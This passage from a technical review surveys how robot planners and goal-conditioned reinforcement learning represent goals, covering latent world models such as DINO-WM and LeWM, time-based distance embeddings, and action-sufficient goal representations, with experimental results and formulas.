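3. Keep the best tenth or so, and draw the next batch from a distribution fitted to them.
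4. Repeat this, often 30 times, and use the mean of the final distribution as the plan.

The robot then normally executes the first few actions, takes a new image and plans again, which corrects some of the prediction errors.

Zhou and colleagues tested this on 50 random pairs of starts and goals per task. In Push-T, where the robot has to push a T-shaped block into a given position and rotation, DINO-WM succeeded in 90% of trials, compared with 30% for the earlier world model DreamerV3.

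Much of this depended on the embedding. DINOv2 produces a separate vector for each patch of the image, whereas many encoders produce one vector for the whole image. Zhou and colleagues also tried three such encoders: an earlier DINO network, R3M (designed for robotics), and ResNet-18 (pretrained on ordinary photographs). The table gives the success rates in per cent.

| Encoder | Maze | Wall | Reach | Push-T |
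|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, one vector per patch | 98 | 96 | 92 | 90 |
| DINO, one vector | 96 | 58 | 60 | 44 |
| R3M, one vector | 94 | 34 | 40 | 42 |
| ResNet-18, one vector | 98 | 12 | 6 | 20 |

All four encoders were good enough for the maze. On the other tasks, the encoders that output a single vector per image did much worse. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to lost spatial detail.

*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) lists several newer models that plan in the same way, including V-JEPA 2-AC, whose encoder learned from video, and LeWorldModel (LeWM). In *LeWorldModel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) trained LeWM's encoder and predictor together from raw images. The model has only 15 million parameters and turns each image into a single vector of 192 numbers.

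If the encoder and predictor are trained together only to predict the next embedding, the encoder can give every image the same vector. The predictions are then perfect, but every scene is at distance 0 from every goal. LeWM prevents this with a second loss that pushes the embeddings towards a normal distribution with equal spread in all directions.

LeWM beat DINO-WM on Push-T and planned up to 48 times faster, so a single vector can be enough if the encoder has trained on images from the task. DINO-WM did slightly better at moving a cube with a robot arm and also won on Two-Room, a simple navigation task. Neither of LeWM's losses includes goals or success, so the distance between two embeddings isn't guaranteed to reflect how far the block still has to move.

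### What the distance measures in Push-T

An attempt at Push-T succeeds if the block ends within 20 units and 20 degrees of its target, in an arena 512 units wide. LeWM's planner uses only the distance between embeddings, not this test. In *Spoofing the Latent State*, Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues (2026) studied what affects that distance by changing one thing at a time in 4,000 simulated scenes and measuring how far the embedding moved.

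The block affected the embedding most. Moving it by one pixel shifted the embedding about three times as far as moving the agent (the disc that does the pushing) by one pixel. Copying only the block's position and angle from one scene into another reproduced 99% of the average squared distance between the two scenes, while copying only the agent's position reproduced 44%. The two figures add up to more than 100% because the effects of separate changes aren't additive. The embedding's greater sensitivity to the block suits Push-T because the task is about the block, even though the encoder was trained without that information.

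But the latent distance levels off quickly as the block moves away. In images 224 pixels wide, when the block is displaced by 16 pixels, the embedding is already 59% as far away as that of an unrelated scene, and at 32 pixels it is 88% as far. Pixel distance has a similar problem once the two patches no longer overlap. If the block is far from its target, a plan that halves the remaining distance may score hardly better than one that achieves nothing.

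This affects how to interpret an earlier result from Hu and colleagues, who found a rank correlation of 0.13 between the squared distance between embeddings and the squared distance between the true states. A correlation of 1 would mean that both distances put all pairs of scenes in the same order, and 0 that the orders are unrelated. They concluded that the physical state barely influences LeWM's distance. Bhosikar and colleagues got the same overall figure, but found a correlation of 0.41 among the closest 5% of pairs and 0.57 among the closest 0.1%. Most pairs of scenes are so far apart that their distances are all near the ceiling, which lowers the overall correlation.

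Their explanation is convincing, and it means the embedding contains useful information about the block near the goal. But a correlation of 0.41 still leaves many nearby pairs in the wrong order, and a planner that starts far from the goal gets little guidance under either interpretation.

Fixing this by choosing coordinates, as Lee and colleagues did, would also be hard. Capturing 90% of the embedding's response to the block's position takes 52 of its roughly 101 active dimensions, and those same 52 capture 60% of its response to the agent. The direction the embedding moves in also changes as the block moves, so no fixed axis represents the block.

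The distance also depends on the goal image in ways a person can't check by eye. Bhosikar and colleagues found that an imperceptible change to the image cut the success rate from 87% to 32%.

### Making the distance more useful

A reproduction of LeWM on Two-Room reached 94% of goals 25 steps away, but only 26% of goals 100 steps away. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) attributes this drop to the planning objective rather than the model's predictions. Of three versions of the model, the one with the least accurate one-step predictions was the best at reaching distant goals. The ceiling in Push-T may not fully explain the drop in Two-Room, which is a different environment, but a distance that gives little guidance when the goal is far away would produce this pattern.

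*Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) starts the robot in a small area around the goal, where the raw latent distance is often a good guide, and uses that distance for planning. In a successful attempt, later frames should generally be closer to the goal than earlier ones. The method learns a new cost from these comparisons and then gradually extends it to starts further away. It also learns from failed attempts by ranking their frames by how close they came to a successful route. The order of frames is misleading when a route has detours, although most of the successful routes were direct. Other methods train the embedding itself on the time needed to reach a goal.

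Embeddings can also be too imprecise close to the goal. In *Supervise What Decides Success*, Hara and Suzuki (2026) found that all four latent world models they examined encoded the position of the end effector, the part of the robot that touches objects, with a larger error than the success test allows. A planner that uses such an embedding can't distinguish a plan that narrowly succeeds from one that narrowly fails. They added a training loss that makes the quantities in the success test easy to read off the embedding, which raised success by 3.5 percentage points on Push-T and 3.4 on a cube task. The gain is modest, and the method requires someone to decide in advance which physical quantities define success and to record them during training, which goal images were supposed to make unnecessary.

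The embedding can also omit what the robot affects. *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (2026) reports that a LeWM model able to solve Push-T succeeded in less than 1% of trials in scenes with several objects, where only a small part of the image responds to the robot. Adding a loss that trains a small network to predict the robot's action from the embeddings forces the encoder to keep whatever the action changed. With this loss, success rose from 0.3% to 35%.

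In *Dueling World Models*, Li, Fei and colleagues (2026) studied scenes where many things move on their own. When they added up to 30 flickering cells to a 13 by 13 gridworld, the average distance between the embeddings predicted for different actions at the same state fell from about 1.28 to 0.002. A planner can hardly choose between actions when their predicted outcomes are so similar. The paper's solution is to subtract the average prediction over all actions from each prediction, which cancels anything that happens regardless of the action and leaves the action's effect. The researchers also constructed cases where this fails because the distracting motion itself depends on the action.

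### Goals outside the training data

If the recorded trajectories never pass through the place in the goal photograph, the encoder has not trained on such images and may give the goal the embedding of a quite different place. The same risk applies to RIG. Nair and colleagues warn that a VAE can give arbitrary encodings to scenes it never trained on.

The planner scores a plan by comparing its predicted embeddings with the goal embedding. If the goal embedding is in the wrong place, a plan that leads straight to the real goal can still score poorly, and more search can't fix this. The obvious remedy is to collect data that include the goal.

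In a kitchen, this means somebody has to anticipate what people will ask for. Zhou et al. and Maes et al. both list the need for good data coverage as a limitation of their methods.

A new scene doesn't always cause failure. DINO-WM reached 82% of its goals when walls and doors were in positions it had not encountered in training. After training on four block shapes, it succeeded in only 34% of trials that involved pushing blocks of new shapes. The pretrained encoder probably helps with unfamiliar images, but it can't give the predictor information about how an unfamiliar block will slide and turn.

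### Plans that are good only in prediction

A planner can also fail when the goal embedding is fine. *Sampling-based Kinodynamic Planning with World Models* (2026) counts a goal as reached when the predicted embedding comes within a set tolerance of the goal embedding, and notes that this doesn't guarantee success in the real environment. The method relies on replanning to correct the model's errors.

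A longer search can produce worse plans. With 300 sequences in each of 30 rounds, CEM examines 9,000 candidates and favours those with the lowest predicted cost. Some of these are good plans, but others have a low predicted cost because of errors in the model. The longer the search, the more chances it has to find candidates of the second kind. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) points out that the latent cost does not keep the actions or the predicted embeddings close to the training data.

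Tian and colleagues measured how often this happens by executing the current plan after every round of the search. They used DINO-WM on 148 problems in Wall, where the agent has to go through a door into another room. Success peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. Zhou and colleagues reported a much higher 96% for Wall, but their planner could replan along the way, whereas here the agent carried out a single plan from start to finish.

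By round 30, the search had lost 52% of the problems it had solved in an earlier round. Of 13 combinations of model, task and planner, seven lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved, and the other six lost at most 8%. DINO-WM on Push-T lost none of the 46 problems it had solved.

Simple safeguards didn't solve the problem. Restricting actions to the range found in the training data raised success on Wall to 52% but lowered it on two other tasks. The predicted cost didn't help distinguish bad plans from good ones, because the search had already made it low for both. The predicted final scenes also looked realistic.

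Tian and colleagues propose a "round-trip check", in which a small network estimates the movement that would lead from one predicted embedding to the next. If the estimate doesn't match the planned actions, the plan gets a penalty. The models predict only one embedding for every five actions, and many different sets of five lead to the same result, so the check compares only the sum of the five actions. On Wall, the check raised success after 30 rounds from 39% to 76%, with at most 3.1% more planning time. When the robot could replan, it also raised LeWM's success at moving a cube from 70% to 81%.

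The trouble on Wall came partly from the training data. Some recorded positions didn't match the images, and the bad plans exploited these mismatches. Fine-tuning the model on corrected positions gave 82%, slightly better than the check.

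## Goal embeddings built from the time needed to reach a goal

Two images can look nearly the same even though a robot needs a long time to get from one to the other. Suppose a wheeled robot stands against a wall, and its goal is the spot directly on the other side. Images of the two positions from a ceiling camera differ by a few pixels, but the robot has to drive 60 steps through a door to reach the goal. If it tries to reduce the visual difference, it stays against the wall, because each step towards the door makes the image less like the goal. Conversely, flipping a light switch takes a single step but changes every pixel.

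Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training*, found that the embedding distance to a goal image made a poor reward with existing pretrained encoders, including ones that worked well as a robot's vision system. The alternative is to train the embedding so that two situations are close together if the robot can get from one to the other quickly.

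### Contrastive learning

Recordings show which states followed which, so they contain information about reachability. *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) trains a network to distinguish states that came after a given action from states that came from elsewhere in the data. One encoder turns the current state and action into a vector $\psi(s,a)$, another turns the goal into $\varphi(g)$, and their inner product is the score $f(s,a,g) = \psi(s,a)^\top \varphi(g)$.

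For each recorded state and action, the program takes a state $g^+$ from later in the same trajectory. It draws the number of steps in between from a geometric distribution, which makes the near future more likely than the distant future. It also takes an unrelated state $g^-$ from the data. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma(f(s,a,g^+)) + \log\left(1 - \sigma(f(s,a,g^-))\right)\right]$$

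where $\sigma$ converts a score into a probability. The score that maximises this is

$$f^*(s,a,g) = \log \frac{p(g \mid s,a)}{p(g)}$$

Here $p(g \mid s,a)$ is the discounted probability of being at $g$ in the future, and $p(g)$ measures how common $g$ is in the data. The policy learns to choose the action with the highest score. Since $p(g)$ is the same for every action, it doesn't affect the choice.

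This avoids the hindsight bias in the earlier example, where action A always reached $g$ in two steps and action B reached it in one step but only one time in ten. When B fails, the trap is the positive example, so B has few positive examples for $g$. If the agent stays at $g$ once it arrives, $p(g \mid s,a)$ is 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B, which are their true values.

The weakness is that these probabilities describe the policies that collected the data, pooled over all the goals they were pursuing. If the recorded arm usually moved slowly to the shelf, the shelf will seem far away. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that acting on the scores approximately improves the policy, but the proof requires discarding some of the data, which they didn't do in the main experiments because it could hurt performance.

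When trained only on recorded data, contrastive learning beat all the earlier methods on five of six tasks in which a four-legged robot walks through a maze. On the two tasks that use the same large maze and differ only in how the data were collected, it succeeded 49% and 54% of the time, compared with 40% and 48% for the best of those methods.

### Value-implicit pre-training

Videos of people are plentiful, but they don't include actions that a robot could copy. Value-implicit pre-training (VIP), the method of Ma and colleagues, therefore learns only a value, which it defines as the negative distance between two embeddings. Write $D(o,g) = \|\varphi(o) - \varphi(g)\|$ for the distance between a frame $o$ and the last frame $g$ of a clip. VIP minimises

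$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\left[D(o_0,g)\right] + \log \mathbb{E}\left[\exp\left(1 + \gamma D(o',g) - D(o,g)\right)\right]$$

where $o_0$ is the first frame, and $o$ and $o'$ are consecutive frames. (The final formula in the paper has the opposite signs on the two distances in the exponential, which doesn't match its own derivation.) The first term pulls the two ends of the clip together. The second term penalises any frame that isn't about one step further from the goal than the next frame, so the frames in between spread out in order. The result is a distance that falls smoothly as the clip approaches its end.

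Ma and colleagues trained VIP on Ego4D, a large collection of videos of people, and then used it without further training to compute rewards for robots. A planner using these rewards solved about 30% of a set of simulated tasks, and about 45% when it searched for longer. With the other encoders, the planner did worse when it searched for longer, because it found plans that earned a high reward without doing the task.

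VIP's distance is the same in both directions, which is wrong for actions like pouring coffee that are much easier to do than to undo. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) describes Hilbert representations, which also match distances between embeddings to temporal distances. The policy takes a direction in the embedding space as its goal and receives reward for each step that moves the embedding in that direction.

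### Quasimetric learning

A quasimetric is a distance that may depend on direction. The distance from any state to itself is 0, and the triangle inequality holds:

$$d(x,z) \le d(x,y) + d(y,z)$$

The time an optimal policy needs satisfies the triangle inequality, because the best route from $x$ to $z$ can't be longer than the best route that goes through $y$. Wang, Torralba and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning*, also prove the converse, that every quasimetric gives the optimal costs of some environment. Restricting a network to quasimetrics therefore excludes many wrong cost functions without excluding any that could be optimal.

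Their objective pushes all pairs of states as far apart as possible without letting any recorded step exceed its cost $c$, which is usually 1:

$$\max_d \ \mathbb{E}_{s,g}\left[d(s,g)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(s,s') \le c \ \text{ for every recorded step } s \to s'$$

Suppose the recorded steps form two routes from the table to the shelf, one of 50 steps and one of 70. The triangle inequality limits the distance to at most 50, and the maximisation pushes it up to that limit. Wang and colleagues compare this to pulling apart two objects joined by several chains, where the shortest chain limits how far apart they can move. A route can combine steps from different recordings, so the method can find a short route that no single recording contains.

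In MountainCar, a simple task where a car must build momentum to climb a hill, the data came from random driving. Quasimetric learning was the only method tested that accurately recovered the true distances. The same objective failed with a symmetric distance.

Wang and colleagues prove that their objective recovers the optimal distances if the data cover enough of the environment and the environment is deterministic. The second condition matters in the example with actions A and B, where B's one success in ten is a recorded step from the start to $g$. That step limits the distance to at most 1, and the nine failures don't raise the limit. *Learning Goal-Reaching Quasimetric Geometry From Finite-Time Reachability* (2026) describes a later variant, Eikonal-QRL, which derives its constraints from continuous time but still assumes a deterministic environment.

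### A goal as a list of distances

Park and colleagues describe a goal by how long it takes to get there from everywhere else. If the environment has $K$ states, the *dual goal representation* of $g$ is the list

$$\varphi^\vee(g) = \left[d^*(s_1,g),\, d^*(s_2,g),\, \ldots,\, d^*(s_K,g)\right]$$

Take a corridor of five cells, where the robot can move one cell to the left or right at each step. Each row of this table is the list for one goal:

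| Goal | From cell 1 | From cell 2 | From cell 3 | From cell 4 | From cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Cell 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Cell 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Cell 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cell 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the robot is in cell 2 and its goal is the list [3, 2, 1, 0, 1]. Moving left would take it to cell 1, where the entry is 3, and moving right would take it to cell 3, where the entry is 1, so it goes right.

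Bending the corridor into a U, so that only a wall separates cells 1 and 5, doesn't change the lists, and the two ends are still four steps apart. The lists can also represent one-way routes. If a door between cells 3 and 4 lets the robot pass only to the right, the list for cell 2 becomes [1, 0, 1, ∞, ∞].

Park and colleagues prove two theorems about these lists. The first, *sufficiency*, is that a policy can act optimally when its only inputs are the current state and the goal's list. The proof constructs such a policy, which picks the action

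$$\arg\max_a \ \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim p(\cdot \mid s,a)}\left[\gamma^{d^*(s',g)}\right]$$

by looking up the entry for each state $s'$ to which the action might lead. Since $\gamma^{d^*}$ is the optimal value, this action is optimal. The theorem assumes discrete states and actions, though Park and colleagues expect it to extend to continuous states, and it assumes that the list is complete and exact. It proves only that a suitable policy exists. The one in the proof has to know where every action leads, which a real policy would have to learn.

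The second theorem, *noise invariance*, assumes that each observation, such as a photograph, comes from exactly one underlying state, such as the positions of the arm and the mug, and that success depends only on this state. Two photographs of the same state then have the same list, even if one is darker. This follows almost directly from the assumptions, because success does not depend on lighting. A spoon that the arm can move would be part of the state, so the list would still depend on the spoon's position.

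### From the list to a learned vector

A real robot has far too many states to list, and nobody gives it the true distances. Park and colleagues therefore learn a value function of the form

$$V(s,g) = \psi(s)^\top \varphi(g)$$

and use the vector $\varphi(g)$, usually 256 numbers, in place of the list. Multiplying it by $\psi(s)$ for any state $s$ gives the value of starting there, from which one can compute the distance. This is the two-stream design of Schaul and colleagues, now used mainly for its goal vector.

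The training method, implicit Q-learning, works from recorded data. A second network $Q(s,a,g)$ learns to predict $r(s,g) + \gamma\, \psi(s')^\top \varphi(g)$, the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Training then fits $V$ to $Q$ with a loss that penalises underestimates more than overestimates, which moves $V$ towards the value of the best recorded action. Finally, a separate algorithm trains the policy $\pi(a \mid s, \varphi(g))$ without changing $\varphi$.

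The experiments covered 20 tasks from OGBench, a benchmark for learning to reach goals from recordings. The policy received the state as numbers in 13 tasks and as images in the other seven. The table shows success rates in per cent for some of these tasks. The policies were trained with GCIVL, which learns a value function and then imitates the recorded actions, giving more weight to the better ones. "Raw" means that the policy received the goal state or image itself.

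| Task | Raw | VIP | Dual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot in a large maze (antmaze-large) | 16 | 9 | 28 |
| Four-legged robot dribbling a ball | 47 | 2 | 31 |
| Arm moving one cube | 52 | 40 | 89 |
| Arm moving two cubes | 35 | 3 | 60 |
| Arm rearranging everyday objects | 46 | 23 | 72 |
| Average of all 13 tasks without images | 34 | 9 | 41 |
| Arm moving one cube, from images | 53 | 39 | 58 |
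| Arm solving a 4×4 button puzzle, from images | 65 | 0 | 0 |

On the tasks without images, dual representations had the best average score when used with GCIVL or contrastive learning, and tied for the best when used with a third algorithm, which imitates the recordings. VIP's low scores here suggest that an embedding can provide a useful reward but still be a poor way to specify a policy's goal.

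The image results are more mixed than the paper's summary implies. Dual representations matched or beat raw images on five of the seven tasks but scored 0 on the two button puzzles, so they averaged 30% over all seven, compared with 38% for raw images. Park and colleagues attribute the failures to how the network combines its inputs. A policy given a raw goal image can stack it with the current image and process both together, but a goal embedding requires processing the goal image separately. When they made the raw-image policy process the two images separately, it also scored 0 on the puzzles.

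Replacing the inner product with a symmetric distance lowered the average on the tasks without images from 42% to 38%. Dual representations were also more robust than raw goals to random noise added to the goals at test time.

Park and colleagues also tested exact distances in a puzzle called Lights Out, where pressing a button switches its own light and its neighbours'. They described each board by its distances from 64 random boards. An agent given these distances learned much faster and solved more puzzles than one given the raw boards. However, they used the distances to describe both the goal and the current state, so we can't tell from this experiment which of the two caused the gain.

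### What happens when the distances are wrong

Most of this research assumes that more accurate distances lead to better behaviour. *NFTR* (2026) is an exception because it uses the triangle inequality to measure detours even when the distances are inaccurate. Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues tested the assumption in *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* They used OGBench mazes, where a program can compute the exact number of maze cells between any two places. They replaced Park and colleagues' learned vector with a list of the goal's exact distances from 256 recorded states, or 64 in the simplest mazes, and left the rest of the training unchanged.

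Exact distances gave no consistent advantage over learned ones. They were clearly better in two of nine comparisons, clearly worse in one, and not clearly different in the other six. With GCIVL, exact distances averaged 48% over five mazes and learned distances averaged 51%.

Sakib and colleagues then added noise to the exact distances. To measure the damage, they estimated the distance from a state $s$ to the goal by finding the best route through one of the recorded states $a_i$,

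$$\hat d(s,g) = \min_i \left[d(a_i,s) + \varphi_i(g)\right]$$

and compared the order of these estimates with the order of the true distances. The most severe noise on the largest distances partly reversed the order of distant goals, with a rank correlation of −0.41. Success on antmaze-large fell by only 6.4 percentage points with GCIVL and 5.1 with contrastive learning, and neither drop was statistically distinguishable from zero. The tests weren't precise enough to rule out a modest effect. In one other maze, success with contrastive learning fell from 43% to between 15% and 32%, but these results varied widely between runs and each noisy setting had only two.

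The most extreme test replaced the distances with a fixed list of random numbers for each maze cell, and the policy received the list for the goal's cell. On antmaze-large with GCIVL, the policy scored 31.9% with these random codes, compared with 30.0% with exact distances and 32.2% with the learned vector. The policy can presumably learn what to do for each code separately, because relabelling pairs the code with routes that ended in its cell. This wouldn't work for a cell that was never a goal in training, since its code is unrelated to its neighbours' codes.

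### Describing where the robot is

The same random codes had a much larger effect when they described the robot's current position. Adding the code for its current cell to the observation raised the success rate on antmaze-large to about 71%. Exact distances again helped slightly less than the random codes.

These codes require a map of the maze. Sakib and colleagues therefore also tried *position features*, which need only the robot's coordinates. They multiply the coordinates by a fixed matrix $B$ of random frequencies and add the sines and cosines of the results to the observation:

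$$\tilde s = \left[s;\ \sin(2\pi B\,xy);\ \cos(2\pi B\,xy)\right]$$

This turns two coordinates into 256 additional numbers. Combined with the learned goal vector, it raised GCIVL's success on antmaze-large from 32% to 84% and roughly doubled success for a humanoid robot in a medium-sized maze. The exact mechanism is unknown, but the network may have had trouble using the robot's position because it makes up only two of the 29 numbers in the ant's original observation. Doubling the width of the policy network didn't help, and rescaling the coordinates to a standard range cut success to 7%.

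With position features, the learned goal vector still added about 13 points over raw goals, which reached 71% success. Exact distances became useful when the network processed them with cross-attention, in which the current state determines how much weight each entry in the list gets. They then reached 63% success, compared with 36% for learned distances.

These results all come from navigation tasks in which the policy receives its coordinates as numbers. Sakib and colleagues didn't test position features on images. None of their changes helped in mazes where the robot is a point, because its coordinates already make up most of the observation. They report that the benefits don't carry over to manipulation, but the manipulation results they give are for cross-attention, which did worse than the standard network on one task and no better on another. When a robot arm moves cubes, no single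 pair of coordinates describes where everything is.

The two papers are more compatible than their titles suggest. Park and colleagues show that a learned, time-based vector is often a better goal input than the raw goal, especially for moving cubes. In antmaze-large, though, accurate distances can't explain the improvement over raw goals, which scored about 16%, because a random code did as well as the learned vector. This suggests that the improvement came mainly from making goals easier to tell apart. In one of Park and colleagues' tests, taking the policy directly from the distance network, without learning a second value function, raised success in this maze from 28% to 58%, which also points to a bottleneck elsewhere. Sakib and colleagues didn't corrupt the distances in the cube tasks, so accurate distances may still matter there.

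Time-based distances have also helped in manipulation as a measure of progress. In *PF-RL*, Qing, Kong and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on the internal features of a vision-language-action model so that the distance between the current and final observations matches the time remaining. Training then makes actions that reduce this distance more likely. The policy still takes its goal from the instruction, so the results test the distance as a training signal, not as a goal input. On LIBERO, a widely used benchmark of simulated manipulation tasks, the method reached 99.1%, compared with 97.1% for a standard method with the same starting model and training budget. The gap was larger on four harder two-armed tasks, where the method reached 92% and the standard method 79%. The method also did better than a version that predicted progress directly as a single number.

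## Goals with similar embeddings that need different actions

An embedding can contain the exact distance to a goal and still be useless for choosing an action. Hyeon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations*, show this with an agent on the integer line. The agent stands at an integer $s$, the goal is an integer $g$, and the only actions are one step to the left (−1) and one step to the right (+1). The reward is −1 per step until arrival, so the optimal value depends only on the distance:

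$$V^*(s,g) = -\frac{1-\gamma^{|s-g|}}{1-\gamma}$$

Suppose an encoder receives both the state and the goal and outputs the distance $|s-g|$. This distance is enough to compute the exact value. But goals one step to the left and one step to the right both get the embedding 1 and the value −1, so the policy acts the same way for both, although they need opposite actions. If the two goals are equally common, the policy's first step will be wrong half the time. An encoder that outputs $s-g$ avoids this because it gives 1 for the left goal and −1 for the right one.

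### Value-sufficient and action-sufficient embeddings

Write $S$, $G$, $A$ and $Z$ for the state, the goal, the optimal action and the embedding, all treated as random variables. Hyeon and colleagues measure a policy's error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. The average gap between the optimal policy, which receives the full goal, and a policy that receives only the embedding splits into two parts:

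$$\mathbb{E}\left[D_{\text{KL}}\big(P(A \mid S,G)\,\|\,\pi(A \mid S,Z)\big)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[D_{\text{KL}}\big(P(A \mid S,Z)\,\|\,\pi(A \mid S,Z)\big)\right] + I(A;G \mid S,Z)$$

The first part is modelling error, which more data or a better network can reduce. The second part, $I(A;G \mid S,Z)$, is the information about the optimal action that is in the goal but missing from the state and the embedding. Training the policy further can't reduce it. In the integer example, with both goals equally likely, the distance embedding loses one bit, the choice between left and right.

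An embedding is *action-sufficient* if $I(A;G \mid S,Z) = 0$. It is *value-sufficient* if $I(V;G \mid S,Z) = 0$, which means the state and the embedding determine the optimal value $V$. The distance embedding is value-sufficient but not action-sufficient.

The reason is that a value is only one number, and many goals can share it. For a value-sufficient embedding, Hyeon and colleagues prove that

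$$I(A;Z \mid S,V) + I(A;G \mid S,Z) = I(A;G \mid S,V)$$

The right-hand side measures how much the optimal action depends on the goal among goals of equal value. The first term on the left is the part of this dependence that the embedding captures, and the second is the part it loses. Training an encoder only to predict values does not reward it for capturing any of this dependence.

One can calculate these quantities exactly in a small enough world. Hyeon and colleagues built a 4 by 4 grid with an agent, a red cube and a blue cube, where each goal specifies a cube and a target cell. The table shows how much information four embeddings lose.

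| Embedding | Value information lost | Action information lost |
|---|---|---|
| Full relative positions | 0 | 0 |
| Directions without distances | 0.99 | 0.0003 |
| Distances without directions | 0 | 0.08 |
| Optimal value only | 0 | 0.23 |

They also generated 2,000 random embeddings and had agents act on them. Success depended much more on the action information than on the value information. Knowing which way to go was a good basis for control, even with little information about how long the task would take.

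### Training the embedding through the policy

The same problem appears with a simulated robot arm. HIQL, an offline method, uses two policies. The upper policy picks a subgoal some steps ahead and passes it as an embedding to the lower policy, which picks the actions to reach it. The embedding has only ten numbers here, and HIQL learns it as part of its value function.

To test the lower policy alone, Hyeon and colleagues replaced the upper policy with an oracle on OGBench's cube tasks. The oracle gave the lower policy true states from further along an optimal route as subgoals. Even with these perfect subgoals, the lower policy succeeded much less often with the value-trained embedding than with one trained as part of the policy itself. The value estimates reliably rose along the optimal route, so bad estimates don't explain the failure.

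They then ran the complete system, in which the upper policy has to predict the subgoal's embedding. The success rates, in per cent, were:

| Task | Value-trained embedding | Policy-trained embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Two cubes | 26 | 42 |
| Three cubes | 16 | 41 |
| Four cubes | 1 | 28 |
| Everyday objects | 56 | 78 |
| Cubes, from images | 5 | 53 |
| Everyday objects, from images | 23 | 53 |

The policy-trained embedding comes from an imitation loss like GCSL's, which here trains the encoder together with the policy:

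$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{act}} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log \pi(A \mid S, \varphi(S,G))\right]$$

The embedding can't discard more action information than the gap between this loss and its lowest possible value. If the policy predicts the optimal actions almost as well as possible, its embedding must keep almost all the information relevant to them. The proof assumes that the recorded actions are optimal. Real recordings contain poor actions too, so the method gives more weight to the better ones.

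A subgoal representation can keep all of the information and still work poorly in the complete system. The raw subgoal is action-sufficient by definition, but using it directly gave only 27% on two cubes and 23% on three, probably because the upper policy then had to predict every irrelevant detail. An embedding trained on the Q-function reached 42% and 32%. That fits the theory, because the values of all the actions determine which action is best. The choice of method also matters. On two cubes, a simpler method without subgoals reached 69%, well above any version of HIQL, although it reached only 1% on four.

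This is consistent with Park and colleagues' proof that the list of distances to a goal from every state is sufficient for optimal control. Their encoder receives only the goal. If it gave two goals the same vector, and that vector determined the exact value from every state, the two goals would have equal values everywhere. The distance from the first goal to itself is 0, so the distance from it to the second would also be 0, and they would be the same goal. An encoder that receives only the goal and preserves exact values therefore can't merge different goals. HIQL's encoder also receives the current state, so it can reduce the goal to a distance from that state.

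However, learned values are never exact. In the earlier example with goals one step to the left and right of the agent, the two goals' values differ by at most 0.02 anywhere on the line if the reward is 1 on arrival and $\gamma = 0.99$. A network with errors of that size could easily give the two goals nearly the same vector.

### How steep the policy has to be

If two embeddings are close but not identical, some policy can still give them different actions. The difficulty is how sharply its output must change. Suppose that in any given state, the output changes by at most $L$ times the change in the embedding:

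$$|\pi(s,z_1) - \pi(s,z_2)| \le L\,\|z_1 - z_2\|$$

Suppose the two goals need the actions −1 and +1, and their embeddings are 0.05 apart. The actions differ by 2, so $L$ must be at least 2 / 0.05 = 40. If training keeps $L$ below 10, the two actions will differ by less than 0.5, and the robot will make fairly similar movements for goals that need opposite ones.

A policy with $L = 40$ also amplifies errors in the encoder. If noise in the camera image shifts the embedding by 0.01, the action can change by 0.4, a fifth of its range. A shift of 0.025 towards the other goal puts the embedding halfway between the two, where the policy outputs 0 if it changes evenly from one action to the other. That may be harmless on a line, but if a robot has to pass a post on the left or the right, the average of the two actions steers it into the post.

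If the error along the line between the two embeddings is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.01, the embedding ends up nearer the wrong goal in 0.6% of cases. With a standard deviation of 0.025 this happens in 16% of cases, and with 0.05 in 31%. These percentages depend on the distance between the goals relative to the noise. Multiplying every embedding by 20 would reduce the required $L$ to 2, but it would also multiply the noise by 20, so the percentages wouldn't change. How often the robot encodes the goal also matters, because if it encodes a photograph once and reuses the vector, the same error affects every step of the attempt.

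These figures are illustrative, not measured on a robot. Real policies have many inputs, and their outputs can change sharply along some directions in input space and very little along others.

### Opposite instructions with similar vectors

Text encoders often put opposites close together. Older encoders learn each word's vector from the words around it. "Open" and "close" both appear near "door", "drawer" and "box", so they get similar vectors even though they require opposite actions from a robot. In *Embodying pre-trained word embeddings through robot actions* (2021), Toyoda, Suzuki and colleagues give "fast" and "slowly" as another example and warn that such vectors can lead to unexpected behaviour when a robot receives a word it hasn't trained on. Newer encoders process whole sentences, but later studies still find the problem in them, according to *Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026).

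The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) used SONAR, a sentence encoder, to compare two long sentences about funding that "may be available" and "may very well be available". Their similarity was 0.96, and it rose to 0.98 after one of them was negated. With the vectors scaled to length 1, the sentences that nearly agree are 0.28 apart and the ones that contradict each other are 0.20 apart. A policy that treated nearby instructions alike would be more likely to confuse the contradictory pair than the pair that nearly agrees. This is a single example, and one word affects the vector less in a long sentence than in a short instruction like "open the box".

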